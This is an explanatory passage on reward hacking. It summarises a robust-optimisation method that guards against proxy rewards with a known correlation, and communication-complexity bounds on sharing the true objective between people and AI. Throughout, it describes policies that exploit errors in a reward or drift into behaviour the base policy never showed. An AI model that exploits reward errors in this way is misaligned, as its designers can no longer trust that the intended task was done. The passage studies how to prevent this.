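If a designer knows only that a proxy has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward, many different rewards could be the true one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them:

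$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{R \in \mathcal R_r}\; J(\pi, R)$$

where $\mathcal R_r$ is the set of rewards that have the required correlation with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. ("Reference policy" is their name for the base policy.) They solve the inner problem exactly. In the same units as before, the worst true gain is

$$r\,\tilde g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \tilde g^{\,2}}.$$

With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1.5 and $\chi^2 = 4$, this comes to about 0.41, a slightly stronger guarantee than the 0.375 from the earlier bound.

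The researchers used the same five environments and chose $r$ by comparing worst-case results, which doesn't require the true reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Their method had better worst-case results than the chi-squared penalty and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the method maximises the worst-case result.

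In a broader test on the traffic and pandemic tasks, the researchers drew 1,000 plausible rewards for each of several correlations and scored the finished policies on all of them. At most correlations, policies trained with the new method scored higher on average than those trained with the chi-squared penalty, and their scores varied less. Some of this gain came from better estimation. Both methods use a neural network to estimate how far the policy's behaviour has moved, and training that network for longer also made the chi-squared penalty more robust.

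Liu and colleagues also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This assumption makes the worst case less extreme and shows designers which features a policy could exploit. The version gave the best results when the worst-case reward used only those features, but its performance declined when the evaluation added features missing from training. In the pandemic task, the missing feature was political cost, so this version has the same weakness as the courier's original reward.

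Some policies in these experiments did things that the reference policy never did. The correlation places no limit on how low the true reward for such behaviour could be. The researchers left those runs out of the worst-case scores and reported separately how often the behaviour occurred. A developer relying on the guarantee would need to prevent such behaviour.

### Does a large task make hacking unavoidable?

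Setting any of these limits requires some knowledge of the true objective. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how much communication it takes to share that knowledge. In the simplest case, a person and an AI system consider a task with $D$ possible states, each with a value between 0 and 1. They exchange messages until, with probability above $1-\delta$, their estimates of the average value differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Both reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power and cooperate fully, but they may start with different beliefs about which states are likely.

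Nayebi proves that they can reach agreement after a number of messages on the order of

$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

For $M$ tasks, $N$ participants and $D$ states, the figure is $MN^2D + M^3N^7/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$. A situation described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about $10^{30}$ states, so a process that takes $D$ messages would never finish. Limited computing power and noisy messages add delays that grow exponentially with the number of states, tasks and participants.

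Some argue that hacking is unavoidable in large task spaces because people can check only a tiny share of the states. Some errors in the reward will therefore remain, and the model may learn to exploit them. If a reward is wrong in one state in a million, 10,000 random checks have only about a 1 percent chance of catching the error.

This makes hacking hard to rule out but doesn't prove that it must occur. The term that grows with $D$ is part of an upper bound, so it shows that about $D$ messages are enough, not that fewer would fail. Nayebi's lower bound shows that agreement can't be fast when the number of tasks or participants is exponentially large, which is a different problem. Starting beliefs also matter: Nayebi cites an earlier result by Aaronson that two participants who share them need only about $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages, however many states there are.

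An undiscovered error also does harm only if the policy reaches it, and a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour makes that less likely. Counting states can exaggerate how much people need to communicate. Nayebi points to strategies that avoid the explosion in the number of states. A general rule, such as the courier's fixed penalty for every near miss, can sometimes do this.
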